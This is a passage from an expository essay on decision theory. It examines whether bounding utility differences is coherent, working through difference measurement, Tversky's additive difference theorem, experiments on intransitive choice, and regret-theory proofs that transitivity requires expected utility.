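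The argument doesn't apply to a bounded utility function, because the same difference in v can add different amounts of utility depending on the starting value. With u = v/(v + 10), going from 0 to 10 adds 1/2, while going from 10 to 20 adds 1/6. So if v has no upper limit, we can have any two of these properties but not all three: a limit on D, additivity over triples, and a D that depends only on the difference in value. If we bound totals, D no longer depends only on the difference in value, which is why value in a distant galaxy could change the right choice in the earlier example. We lose additivity if we bound differences instead.

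Some small sets of outcomes are exceptions. With values 0, 1 and 3, the positive differences are 1, 2 and 3, and the only condition is f(3) = f(1) + f(2). We could set f(1) = 1, f(2) = 1.5 and f(3) = 2.5, which gives the outcomes utilities of 0, 1 and 2.5. This f can be nonlinear because no difference occurs twice. If we add an outcome worth 2, we also need f(2) = f(1) + f(1), so with f(1) = 1, f(2) must be 2 and f(3) must be 3.

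The exception does not help someone who wants to use a cap or an arctangent, because each further unit of difference then adds no more than the unit before it. In the example, the third unit adds more than the second (1 compared with 0.5). If the additions never grow, f(3) = f(1) + f(2) holds only when all three units add the same amount, and then the limit has no effect on these outcomes.

### Ranking differences without numbers

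People can often say which of two improvements is bigger, though they can rarely put a number on either. In 1926, the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch tried to build a measure of utility from such comparisons. Bjerkholt and Dupont, in *Ragnar Frisch's Axiomatic Approach in Econometrics*, believe his axioms may have been the first for consumer behavior. Frisch imagined asking someone to compare changes in what they own, such as getting a little more bread when they have plenty and getting a little more when they have hardly any. He assumed that the person can compare any two changes and that the comparisons are transitive. He also assumed that small changes add up: if the person prefers α to β and γ to δ, where α and γ start from one position and β and δ from another, then they prefer α and γ together to β and δ together.

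From comparisons of changes at a single position, we can learn only the relative utility of a little more of each good at that position. Comparing changes across positions gives the relative size of any two such marginal utilities, leaving only the unit to choose. Frisch knew that the questions had to be posed carefully. For example, a passionate smoker choosing between 50 Havana cigars and a carload of peaches will take the peaches if he may sell them, but probably the cigars if he may not.

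His axioms got little attention before the Second World War, partly because they appeared in a journal with a small circulation. Bjerkholt and Dupont also think the axioms may have lacked some mathematical conditions. Franz Alt gave a more rigorous treatment in 1936, as part of a debate among Austrian economists. Moscati (2013) reports in *Austrian Debates on Utility Measurement from Menger to Hayek* that most of these economists thought people can rank utilities but not measure them, and admitted that people can also rank differences in utility. Morgenstern also took part in the debate, years before his theorem with von Neumann.

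For differences to fit a single scale, one condition is essential. Write ab for the advantage of a over b. Then:

If ab is at least a′b′, and bc is at least b′c′, then ac is at least a′c′.

Any utility function satisfies this condition, because we can add the two inequalities. Distances along a straight road satisfy it too. The economist Georgios Gerasimou calls the condition Concatenation. Paul Samuelson pointed out in 1938 that measuring utility by differences depends on it, and he saw no reason why anyone's preferences should obey such an "arbitrary restriction" (recounted in Gerasimou 2019, *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*). Samuelson was right that it does not follow from transitivity, since someone can rank all differences from largest to smallest and still violate it.

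A cap on differences violates the condition. Suppose differences count only up to 10. Outcomes worth 10 and 100 then have equal advantages over an outcome worth 0, so by the condition they should also have equal advantages over an outcome worth 5. But under the cap, those advantages are 5 and 10. The arctangent avoids this problem because it never gives two unequal differences the same number, so it ranks differences in exactly the same order as v.

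### From a ranking to a scale

Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, prove that eleven axioms are enough to turn such a ranking into a scale. Besides the usual ordering conditions and a version of the essential condition for neighboring intervals, they assume that every two outcomes have a midpoint. They also assume that a finite number of equal steps, each no larger than a given difference, is enough to get from one outcome to another. In the proof, we choose two outcomes that are not equally good and take the difference between them as the unit. We then repeatedly halve the unit by finding midpoints, and count how many of the small parts cover any other difference. As the parts shrink, the size of that difference, measured in units, settles on one number. The resulting u is unique except for its zero and its unit.

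These axioms allow u to have a ceiling but do not require one. For example, all the numbers from 0 to 1, compared in the ordinary way, satisfy all eleven. A bounded scale has room for only a limited number of steps of a given size, so a person with a bounded u cannot regard each additional life saved as an equal improvement indefinitely.

Suppes and Winet also describe how to find out which differences a person considers larger. In one test, a homemaker receives a toaster and a waxer and may exchange either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice shows which exchange she considers the bigger improvement, provided that the value of one appliance does not depend on which others she has. Another test uses an event the person considers as likely as not. One gamble gives x if the event happens and w if it does not, and the other gives z if it happens and y if it does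 not. Someone who maximizes expected utility prefers the second gamble exactly when z's advantage over w is greater than x's advantage over y.

The tests can disagree. Suppose someone regards going from 0 to 10 as just as big an improvement as going from 10 to 20, but ranks gambles by expected utility with u = v/(v + 10). Let x and w be worth 10, y worth 0 and z worth 20. The person then prefers 10 for certain, with utility 1/2, to an even chance of 20 or 0, with expected utility 1/3. Under the gambling test, this preference is evidence that the step from 0 to 10 is larger. Gerasimou reports a long line of writers who objected that utilities derived from gambles mix strength of preference with attitude to risk. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) describe Suppes as treating utility as a measure of preference differences while still tying it to choices. Someone who accepts the objection can use v to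 compare differences and u to rank gambles.

In 1971 David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Suppes and Amos Tversky gave difference measurement its standard form in *Foundations of Measurement*. They assume a complete and transitive ranking of differences that reverses when we swap the two outcomes in each pair. They also assume the essential condition. Equal steps must eventually cover any difference, and there must be enough outcomes that, for example, if cd is smaller than ab, some outcome lies exactly as far above b as c lies above d.

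That last requirement is hard to meet with only a few outcomes, because a finite set can satisfy conditions of this kind only if neighboring outcomes are equally far apart, as Gerasimou explains. Without such conditions, a ranking that fits a utility function may not determine that function. Gerasimou (2020), in *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities*, gives the example of utilities 10, 6 and 0, which rank all differences in the same order as utilities 10, 7 and 0. A gamble with a 65% chance of the best outcome and a 35% chance of the worst has an expected utility of 6.5 on both scales, so it is better than the middle outcome on the first scale but worse on the second.

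With four outcomes, the essential condition no longer guarantees a utility function. Let a, b, c and d run from best to worst, and suppose someone ranks the differences in the order ad, bd, ac, bc, ab, cd, from largest to smallest. In any utility function, bd plus ab must equal ac plus cd, because both sums equal ad. But this person ranks bd above ac and ab above cd, so no utility function fits. The logician Dana Scott found the exact condition for finite sets in 1964. It rules out every contradiction of this sort, however many steps are involved, but nobody has found a simple way to say what it means for a person's choices.

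Gerasimou replaces all this with a much weaker requirement, that if a is at least as good as b, and b as c, then ac is at least as large as ab and bc. A computer count of the possible rankings, including those with ties, shows how many more this allows:

| Outcomes | Satisfy the weaker requirement | Also satisfy the essential condition | Fit a utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 | 25 | 25 |
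| 4 | 3,903 | 1,011 | 723 |
| 5 | 5,230,801 | 210,361 | 63,721 |

With five outcomes, only about 1% of the rankings fit a utility function. The share of people whose preferences fit one may differ, since people do not pick their rankings at random. Anyone who ranks differences by subtracting one value of v from another has one of the 63,721 rankings that fit.

### A bounded scale for differences

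If only the order of differences matters, we can replace the numbers in D with any others in the same order. Gerasimou shows that a ranking of differences fits a utility function exactly when some strictly increasing transformation makes its numbers additive. The original numbers need not be additive, and they can be bounded.

The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, is a good example. It is an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1. Take three outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2, and let D be tanh of the difference in value. Each step of 1 scores 0.762, and the whole difference of 2 scores 0.964. The two steps add up to 1.523, so Sincov's equation fails. But there is another rule that combines the scores s and t of two successive steps correctly:

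(s + t)/(1 + st)

With s = t = 0.762, this gives 1.523/1.580, which is 0.964. A third step gives 0.995, which is tanh(3). However many steps we combine, the result stays below 1. Physicists combine speeds in special relativity by the same formula, with the speed of light set to 1.

The rule behaves much like ordinary addition. How we group the steps does not matter, and we can undo each step by going back. *Atlas as solution of Sincov's inequality* (2016) points out that solving Sincov's equation by fixing one outcome requires only these properties. So the tanh scores satisfy the equation if we read "+" as the new rule. Applying the inverse of tanh turns the new rule back into addition and the bounded scores back into values on an unbounded scale, with 0.762 becoming 1 and 0.964 becoming 2.

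Scores like these are useful as long as we only compare them. Gerasimou goes further and uses plain ranks, from 1 for the smallest improvement upwards, but warns that a rank of 4 does not mean an improvement twice as large as a rank of 2. In one example, a football fan values tickets for three matches at 2,000, 1,500 and 800 dollars, and another values them at 100, 40 and 20. Suppose one fan gets the first ticket and the other gets the second. Adding up dollars favors giving the first ticket to the richer fan, who values it at 500 dollars more than the second, compared with 60 for the other fan. Gerasimou's method gives it to the other fan, for whom going from the second match to the first is a bigger improvement than going from the third to the second. The method involves no addition, but it compares allocations in pairs, and with four or more people the allocations can beat one another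 in a cycle.

Averaging the scores, weighted by probability, requires more than the right order. Suppose the gambles X, Y and Z from the first section have prizes of 2, 1 and 0 instead of 20, 10 and 0. X is better than Y by 1 in two states and worse by 2 in the third, so the average tanh score is (0.762 + 0.762 − 0.964)/3, or about 0.19 in favor of X. Cubing all the scores keeps the differences in the same order but changes 0.762 to 0.442 and 0.964 to 0.896. The average becomes about −0.004, so Y beats X and the whole cycle reverses.

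Someone who wants to average bounded differences could reply that the numbers should come from choices between gambles, not from a ranking of differences. If a person prefers X to Y, then a loss of 2 counts for less than two gains of 1, and cubing the scores would misrepresent that preference. This is a fair answer to the charge that the numbers are arbitrary, but it makes their sizes matter as well as their order. The proof from Sincov's equation therefore applies in full, so the numbers can be the differences of a utility function only if they are additive.

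## 1969: Tversky's theorem on adding up differences

Averaging a bounded f cannot give the same ranking as expected utility, because the scores are not additive. Someone who wants to limit differences might accept this and ask only for a ranking without cycles. Apart from some simple cases, that also requires additivity, as the psychologist Amos Tversky proved in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He was studying when people's choices form cycles, not limits on value, but his theorem covers any rule that scores differences one at a time and adds up the scores.

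### The additive difference model

Options often differ in several respects, or dimensions. Job applicants, for example, differ in intelligence and experience. We can compare two applicants by adding up each one's points and comparing the totals, or we can compare them on one dimension at a time and then weigh the advantages against each other. The additive difference model describes comparison by dimension. If dᵢ is x's value on dimension i minus y's, then x is at least as good as y exactly when

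f₁(d₁) + f₂(d₂) + … + fₙ(dₙ) ≥ 0

The function fᵢ turns a difference on dimension i into a score. It is continuous and increasing, and fᵢ(−d) = −fᵢ(d). If every function is linear, the sum of the scores is x's weighted total minus y's weighted total, so comparing by dimension always agrees with comparing totals. The two methods can disagree if even one function is not linear.

Tversky thought that comparing options one dimension at a time is often easier, because the two values being compared are in the same units. Someone choosing between two houses might feel that the differences in style and location cancel out, and then only have to decide whether the larger house is worth the extra money.

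This way of choosing can produce cycles. Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but knows the test is unreliable, so when two applicants' IQs differ by 3 points or less, they choose the more experienced one. Three applicants have IQs of 120, 123 and 126, and 6, 4 and 2 years of experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, since each has more experience than the next. But the employer prefers the third to the first, because the third's IQ is 6 points higher.

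A cycle can arise even if people give small differences some weight. A car buyer in Tversky's paper starts with the basic model for 2,089 dollars. Power steering brings the price to 2,167 dollars, which seems hardly more. By the same reasoning, the buyer adds a radio for 47 dollars, power brakes for 64 dollars and other extras, until the car is fully equipped and the price is 2,593 dollars. The buyer may then prefer the basic car, because all the extras together are not worth 504 dollars to them. In this example, small price differences get less weight relative to their size than large ones do, whereas with a cap on differences, large ones get less.

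### The theorem and its proof

The theorem states when the additive difference model gives a transitive ranking. It ignores any dimension on which all the options are equal.

- With one dimension, the ranking is always transitive.
- With two dimensions, it is transitive exactly when f₁(d) = f₂(td) for some positive number t and every d. The two functions then differ only in the unit for measuring differences.
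- With three or more dimensions, it is transitive exactly when every function is linear.

The proof uses ties. If x ties with y, and y ties with z, transitivity requires x to tie with z. Suppose x is ahead of y by aᵢ on dimension i, and y is ahead of z by bᵢ. Then x is ahead of z by aᵢ + bᵢ. So whenever the scores of the differences aᵢ add up to zero, and those of the differences bᵢ do too, the scores of the sums aᵢ + bᵢ must also add up to zero.

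With one dimension, this is trivial, because only a difference of zero scores zero.

With two dimensions, x and y tie when an advantage of a on one dimension offsets a disadvantage of b on the other, so that f₁(a) = f₂(b). The condition on ties then requires na to offset nb for every whole number n. Likewise, a/n must offset b/n, because if it offset some other amount, n such steps would add up to a on one dimension but not to b on the other. So any fraction of a offsets the same fraction of b, and because the functions are continuous, this extends to every multiple. The number t in the theorem is b/a.

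With three or more dimensions, we can set all but two of the differences to zero and apply the result for two dimensions. Every pair of functions therefore matches up to a change of unit, and we can choose units that make them all the same function f. Now let advantages of a and b on two dimensions exactly offset a disadvantage of c on another:

f(a) + f(b) = f(c)

If a′ and b′ also offset c′, then by the condition on ties, a + a′ and b + b′ offset c + c′. So c depends additively on a and b, which means c = pa + qb for some fixed numbers p and q. If b is zero, then f(a) = f(c), so c = a and p = 1. Similarly, q = 1. Therefore c = a + b, and f(a) + f(b) = f(a + b). This is Cauchy's equation again, so f is linear.

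Because the functions are continuous, small changes can turn inconsistent ties into a cycle, as in the earlier example with four outcomes. Suppose x ties with y, and y ties with z, but z beats x. If we make x slightly better and z slightly worse, x beats y, y beats z, and z still beats x. If x beats z instead, the opposite changes produce a cycle in the other direction.

The proof assumes that the options cover a continuous range of values, since it divides differences into ever smaller parts. A small set of options may contain no cycle even if f is not linear. Tversky concludes that a nonlinear function must violate transitivity somewhere, but adds that the violation may be very difficult to find without knowing the function's shape.

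### States as dimensions

The difference rule for gambles is a case of this model. Each state is a dimension, and fᵢ(d) = pᵢ·f(d), where pᵢ is the probability of state i. With three or more possible states, the rule is transitive only if f is linear. A bounded f cannot be linear when differences in v are unlimited.

With two states, f does not have to be linear, but the states' functions must match. If the probabilities are p and 1 − p, there must be a number t such that

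p·f(d) = (1 − p)·f(td)

for every d. Let L be the limit that f approaches. As d grows, td grows too, so the left side approaches pL and the right side approaches (1 − p)L. These are equal only if p is 1/2. A bounded f therefore fails with two states as well, unless they are equally likely.

If two states are equally likely and f is strictly increasing, the rule is transitive, but the bound has no effect. X is better than Y exactly when its advantage in one state is larger than its disadvantage in the other, which is the same as having the higher expected value. For example, someone who averages arctangents would accept a coin toss that saves a million lives or loses 999,999.

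A capped function is not strictly increasing, so it falls outside Tversky's original model. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a wider version, the weak additive difference model, in which the functions may have flat parts. With a cap of 10 and two equally likely states, transitivity fails because of ties. A gamble that gives 30 in one state and −20 in the other ties with a certain 0, since the gain and the loss both count as 10. It also ties with a certain 1, even though a certain 1 is better than a certain 0. Strict preferences cannot form a cycle here, because the capped rule ranks one option above another only if the first has a higher expected value.

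### A cycle with different expected values

The three gambles in the first section's cycle gave the same chances of the same outcomes, so someone could reply that they are equally good. Three other gambles rule out this reply. The states are again equally likely, and the cap is 10.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Sum | Sum with each outcome limited to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
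| Y | 10 | 4 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| Z | 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |

Moving from X to Y gives up 10 in state 1 and gains 4 in each of the other two states, which is not worth it because 10 is more than 8. Moving from Y to Z is the same trade, so it is not worth it either. Moving straight from X to Z gives up 20 in state 1 and gains 8 in each of the other two. The loss counts as only 10, while the gains count as 16 in total, so this move is worth it.

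| Comparison | Scores in the three states | Sum with the cap | Sum with 10·tanh(d/10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 10, −4, −4 | 2 | 0.017 |
| Y over Z | 10, −4, −4 | 2 | 0.017 |
| Z over X | −10, 8, 8 | 6 | 3.64 |

Dividing by three gives the averages and doesn't change any of the signs. States 2 and 3 always have the same outcomes, so we could treat them as a single state with probability 2/3. The rule can therefore also produce a cycle with two states that are not equally likely.

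Bounding totals at 10 ranks Y first, Z second and X last, with no cycle. Like the capped rule, it ranks Z above X. But it also ranks Y above X, because X's total of 20 in state 1 counts no more than Y's total of 10. The capped rule gives X its full advantage of 10 over Y in that state, and reduces X's advantage only in the comparison with Z.

The smooth function in the last column also produces a cycle, so the cycle does not depend on the cap's sharp corner. It only just does so, because tanh already reduces a difference of 10 by almost a quarter, which makes giving up 10 barely worse than gaining 4 twice. If we replace the 4s with 3s and the 8s with 6s, the three sums become 1.79, 1.79 and 1.10.

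### Tversky's experiments

Tversky used five gambles, a to e, to test whether people choose in this way. The dimensions here are the prize and the chance of winning, not the states. From a to e, the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in equal steps while the prize fell from 5 dollars to 4, so the expected value rose from 1.46 to 1.83 dollars. Each gamble appeared on a card that showed the chance of winning as the black part of a disc, so neighboring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose the gamble with the larger prize when comparing neighbors, but the one with the better chance of winning when comparing a and e.

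Tversky first gave 18 Harvard students a short screening test and selected the 8 who showed this pattern. Over the next five weeks, each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. People sometimes answer the same question differently, so he counted a gamble as preferred if a student chose it more than half of the time. Transitivity defined by these choice frequencies is called weak stochastic transitivity.

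One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Tversky rejected weak stochastic transitivity at the .05 level for 5 of the 8 students, meaning that, by his calculation, transitive preferences would produce violations that large less than 5% of the time. Another student said afterwards that he chose by the prize when the chances of winning were close and by the chances when they were far apart. When Tversky asked if this could lead to intransitive choices, the student said he did not think so but was not sure.

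In a second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky selected 15 of the students and adjusted the applicants' scores for each one, based on the size of difference that student seemed to ignore. About 31% of the triples were intransitive, compared with the 20% he expected if the underlying preferences satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. None of the students had noticed any intransitivity in their choices.

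### Changing one's mind

A person's choices can form a cycle overall even if their preferences are transitive every time they choose. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), give the example of a professor who meets her student at whichever of two places is closer. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so she ranks the places A, B, C on one day; B, C, A on another; and C, A, B on the third. She therefore chooses A over B on two of the three days, and the same is true of B over C and C over A.

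They propose a different test. Suppose that at each moment a person has some transitive ranking without ties, and that the ranking can change from one moment to the next. Writing P(x, y) for the probability of choosing x over y, any three options must then satisfy

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

The professor passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. Someone who chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, but A over C only 70% of the time, fails because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, even though they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

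The choices of the student who chose e over a in 85% of trials violate 6 of the 20 conditions of this kind that apply to five gambles. But Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that chance could easily explain violations of this size, and they find a significant violation for only one of the eight students. They also note that in 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected a statistical error in the original analysis. With the correction, only one student significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity.

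Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the gamble experiment with 18 students, without screening them, using prizes of about $22 to $28. They added a set of gambles with equal expected values and another with prizes such as movie rentals and coffee. One person significantly violated the conditions in both sets of cash gambles, and nobody else did in any set. In simulations, the test detected an average of 77% of randomly chosen violations, so it was not too weak to find them. They conclude that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences, but accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data.

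The dispute continued with Bayesian methods, which compare how strongly the data support different models. Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober used them in 2014 to compare transitive models with one that allows any choice probabilities. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, review these results and add their own corrected test of weak stochastic transitivity. The same eight students come out very differently:

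| Analysis | Condition | Students who violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky, 1969 | Weak stochastic transitivity | 5 |
| Iverson and Falmagne, 1985 | Weak stochastic transitivity | 1 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues, 2011 | Changing transitive rankings | 1 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014 | Weak stochastic transitivity | 6 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014 | Changing transitive rankings | 3 |
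| Ranyard and colleagues, 2024 | Weak stochastic transitivity | 3 |

The Bayesian counts are of students with strong evidence against the condition, while the other counts are of statistically significant violations. With 20 choices per pair, a transitive model and an intransitive one can both fit the same person's choices well, so a good fit for a transitive model does not show that the person's preferences are transitive.

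### Comparing models of choice

Ranyard, Montgomery and Konstantinidis (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, fitted a simplified version of the additive difference model to six replications of the gamble experiment. This version fitted most people's choices very well, and many of them violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way the model predicted.

This left open whether people give small differences little weight or, like the employer with the IQ scores, ignore them altogether. In 2024, Ranyard and colleagues compared the two explanations using the original data and four replications. For two thirds of the people the models make predictions about, a model that violates weak stochastic transitivity fit best and had strong Bayesian support. For about a fifth of all participants, the additive difference model did significantly better than the model with a threshold.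 For most of the people whose choices strongly supported an intransitive version of the additive difference model, the data were also strong evidence against transitive models.

These are stronger evidence for intransitive preferences than the original significance tests, because they compare specific intransitive rules with transitive ones. But they still concern gambles that Tversky designed to produce cycles.

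There is also some evidence against the additive difference model when options have three or more dimensions. Tversky showed that if the probability of choosing x over y depends only on the total score, anyone who satisfies weak stochastic transitivity must also satisfy a stronger condition. Under the stronger condition, someone who chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time must choose x over z at least as often as they make either of those choices. But *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review by Jörg Rieskamp and colleagues that found many violations of the stronger condition and few of the weaker one. People who violate only the stronger condition cannot be following this version of the model.

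### A test with gambles made for each person

A cap on differences applies within each state, so the most relevant experiment is one that treats states as dimensions. In *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015) weighted each state's score by its probability, as the difference rule does. Earlier experiments had given everyone the same gambles, which might miss the cycles of people with different preferences. Baillon et al. instead measured the difference function of each of 54 students in Rotterdam, then built gambles that should make that student's preferences cycle.

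They began by finding amounts of money that were equal steps apart for the student. For example, they looked for the amount m that made these gambles equally good:

- m with probability 1/3, otherwise 11 euros
- 20 euros with probability 1/3, otherwise 16 euros

The advantage of m over 20 euros then exactly offsets the disadvantage of 11 compared with 16. Replacing the 20 euros with m and asking again gives another step of the same size. On average, five steps led from 20 euros to about 90.

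They next measured how much weight the students gave to larger differences. On average, an advantage of about 13 euros over 20 counted as one step, and an advantage of about 23 euros counted as three. With a linear function, the larger advantage would count as less than two. After they excluded four students who seemed confused, 35 of the remaining 50 had a function that gives large differences more than proportional weight. The other 15 had one that gives them less than proportional weight, as a cap does.

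Finally, the students chose between gambles like these, where the numbers are steps above 20 euros and the states are equally likely:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A is two steps ahead of B in one state and one step behind in each of the other two. B compares the same way with C, and C with A. If a double step counts for more than two single steps, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If it counts for less, as it does under a cap that affects these amounts, B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C.

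Across 14 sets of three gambles, only 6% to 20% of students cycled in either direction, and cycles in the direction that most students' functions predicted were no more common than cycles in the other. In simulations of people who follow such a rule but make mistakes, at least a quarter of the choice patterns were cycles, and under realistic assumptions about half were. Among students whose functions were clearly nonlinear, those with more strongly curved functions cycled more in the predicted direction. But none of the students most likely to cycle according to the models did so in more than three of the 14 sets.

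Prospect theory predicted the choices better. It gives each gamble its own value, so it is transitive, but it adjusts the weight of each outcome according to its probability and its rank within the gamble. These students gave too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. This can also explain why they seemed to give disproportionate weight to large differences, since Baillon and colleagues measured those differences by varying the probabilities. But the measurements used gambles with two outcomes and the tests used gambles with three, so the students may have switched to a simpler way of choosing when the task became harder.

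Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, obtained the opposite result with gambles inspired by a different puzzle. Preferring whichever gamble is more likely to give the better outcome is the difference rule with an extreme f, which counts every advantage equally, whatever its size. This rule can produce cycles, as with the first section's three gambles, each of which is better than the next in two of the three states. Using gambles designed along these lines, they found that a cycle can be the most common pattern of preference, even after they considered explanations in which people's preferences are transitive but change.

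### What choices can show about rationality

The experiments make it plausible that some people sometimes have intransitive preferences, but they do not show how common this is in ordinary life, since most used gambles designed to produce cycles. They also cannot show whether anyone caps very large differences, because someone whose cap is a million lives would choose between prizes of a few dollars exactly as if there were no cap.

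A common pattern of choice can still be a mistake. Most of Tversky's students said that people's preferences are and should be transitive. When one of them was shown his own intransitive choices, he said he must have made a mistake, though he also found the rule behind them reasonable. A 1965 study by Kenneth MacCrimmon suggests that people tend to revise their choices when they see that those choices are intransitive. This is some evidence that people accept transitivity as a standard, but someone who has thought carefully about limiting differences could reject the standard and keep their intransitive choices.

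Tversky considered transitivity one of the most compelling principles of rational behavior, but he doubted that the students were necessarily irrational. Comparing options by dimension saves effort and usually comes close to what a person really prefers. It leads to serious errors mainly when someone designs the options to exploit it, as Tversky had.

This defense works for a car buyer who ignores small price differences to save time, because they can add up the cost of the extras and correct themselves. It fails for someone who believes that a difference of 20 should count as 10, because they aren't using the capped score to approximate a more accurate one. More careful thought would leave their cycle among X, Y and Z in place.

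## 1982 to 2024: regret theory and the proof that transitivity requires expected utility

Someone who keeps such a cycle after careful thought needs a reason for comparing options state by state, and regret may be one. People know they will later compare what they got with what they would have got by choosing differently, and this can affect their choice. David Bell published a theory based on this idea in 1982, and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed it independently. Their theory includes every rule that averages bounded differences. It also leads to a very short proof that such rules produce cycles, and to a more general theorem about rules that do something other than average.

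### Comparing each outcome with the alternative

In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bell argues that expected utility may seem to fail only because money does not fully describe what happens to a person. Someone who wins 10 dollars and then learns that the other option would have paid 20 may feel a loss, and people may accept a lower return to avoid that feeling.

Regret theory represents this with a function ψ(x, y), which scores getting x when the other option would have given y. The score is positive if x is better and negative if y is better. The person prefers X to Y when the average score is positive:

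p₁ψ(x₁, y₁) + p₂ψ(x₂, y₂) + … + pₙψ(xₙ, yₙ) > 0

The score rises with the outcome the person gets and falls with the one they give up. Also, ψ(x, y) = −ψ(y, x), so getting 10 instead of 20 feels exactly as bad as getting 20 instead of 10 feels good.

The difference rule is the case ψ(x, y) = f(v(x) − v(y)), and expected utility is the case ψ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). Regret theory therefore covers both ways of setting a limit, as well as rules that use neither.

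Regret theorists often assume that large differences count more than proportionally, which they call regret aversion. If x is better than y, and y is better than z, then

ψ(x, z) > ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z)

For example, a regret-averse person might score 20 over 10 as 10, 10 over 0 as 10, and 20 over 0 as 25. A cap of 10 would reduce the last score to 10. Additivity requires that score to be 20, so 25 is too high and 10 is too low. A difference rule cannot be both regret averse everywhere and bounded if v has no upper limit. Regret aversion makes f(2d) more than twice f(d), so repeatedly doubling the difference takes the score past any limit.

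An experiment by Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden shows which of the two some people's choices resemble. Bikhchandani and Segal (2021), in *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large*, describe its three gambles:

| Gamble | State 1 (30%) | State 2 (30%) | State 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A significant number of people preferred A to C, C to B, and B to A. Loomes and his colleagues suggested that in state 2 the difference between 8 and 0 matters a lot, while the differences between 8 and 4 and between 4 and 0 do not.

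We can check what this cycle requires by adding up the average scores of the three comparisons. The total is

0.3 × [ψ(18, 4) − ψ(18, 8) − ψ(8, 4)] + 0.3 × [ψ(8, 0) − ψ(8, 4) − ψ(4, 0)]

If all three preferences hold, the total is positive, so at least one large difference must count for more than its two parts combined. Under a cap on differences in money, neither bracket can be positive, so a cap cannot explain these choices, but it can produce the opposite cycle. With a cap of 9, A beats B by 0.3, B beats C by 0.8, and C beats A by 0.1.

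### A proof by rotation

Bikhchandani and Segal's 2021 paper also contains a quick way to find a cycle whenever ψ is not additive. We take any three outcomes x, y and z and assign them to three equally likely states in rotated order:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | x | y | z |
| Y | y | z | x |
| Z | z | x | y |

Compared with Y, X scores ψ(x, y) in state 1, ψ(y, z) in state 2 and ψ(z, x) in state 3. Since ψ(z, x) = −ψ(x, z), the sum is

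ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z) − ψ(x, z)

Comparing Y with Z gives the same three scores in a different order, and so does comparing Z with X. If the sum is positive, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. If it is negative, the cycle runs the other way, so the sum must be zero to avoid a cycle.

A transitive rule must therefore satisfy ψ(x, z) = ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z) for every three outcomes. This is Sincov's equation, and its solutions have the form ψ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y) for some utility function u. The rule therefore ranks gambles by expected utility.

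With values of 20, 10 and 0 and a cap of 10, these are the three gambles from the first section. The sum is 10 + 10 − 10 = 10, which gives the same average of 10/3. For the regret-averse person, who scores the advantage of 20 over 0 as 25, the sum is 10 + 10 − 25 = −5, so the cycle reverses.

Tversky's theorem gave the same result for differences, but his proof required a continuous range of values and functions without flat parts. The rotation proof requires only three equally likely states and the freedom to assign any outcome to any of them. It works for any ψ, including one with a cap.

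### Rules that do not average

In *Transitive regret*, Bikhchandani and Segal (2011) proved that replacing averaging with another way of combining the scores does not solve the problem. For example, it does not help to give unlikely scores weights smaller than their probabilities, as someone who distrusts tiny probabilities might.

Their theorem concerns what they call a regret lottery, which lists the possible scores with their probabilities. When X is compared with Y under the cap, the regret lottery is a 2/3 chance of 10 and a 1/3 chance of −10. A function V assigns a number to each regret lottery, and X is at least as good as Y exactly when that number is at least zero. V can be any continuous function, including the average.

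The theorem assumes that:

- Outcomes are amounts in an interval with a lowest and a highest value.
- ψ is continuous, always rises with the outcome received and always falls with the outcome forgone, and ψ(x, x) = 0.
- Chance works like drawing a number between 0 and 1 at random, so we can divide any event into equally likely parts.
- Preferences over all gambles with finitely many outcomes are complete, transitive and continuous.
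- A gamble that is better in some states and worse in none is better overall.

Preferences that meet these conditions and come from some ψ and V must be expected utility preferences.

Even when outcomes are limited to an interval, the theorem is still a problem for someone who bounds differences, because a bounded f can already be nonlinear between 0 and 20. The arctangent satisfies the condition on ψ, but a cap violates it because it is flat beyond its limit. However, the rotation proof already covers anyone who averages capped scores.

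The theorem allows the scores to be bounded, as long as V reverses the effect of the bound. Suppose ψ(x, y) is tanh(v(x) − v(y)), and V converts each score back into the original difference before averaging. Options are then ranked transitively by expected value, and the bound on ψ doesn't affect any choice.

### How the theorem works

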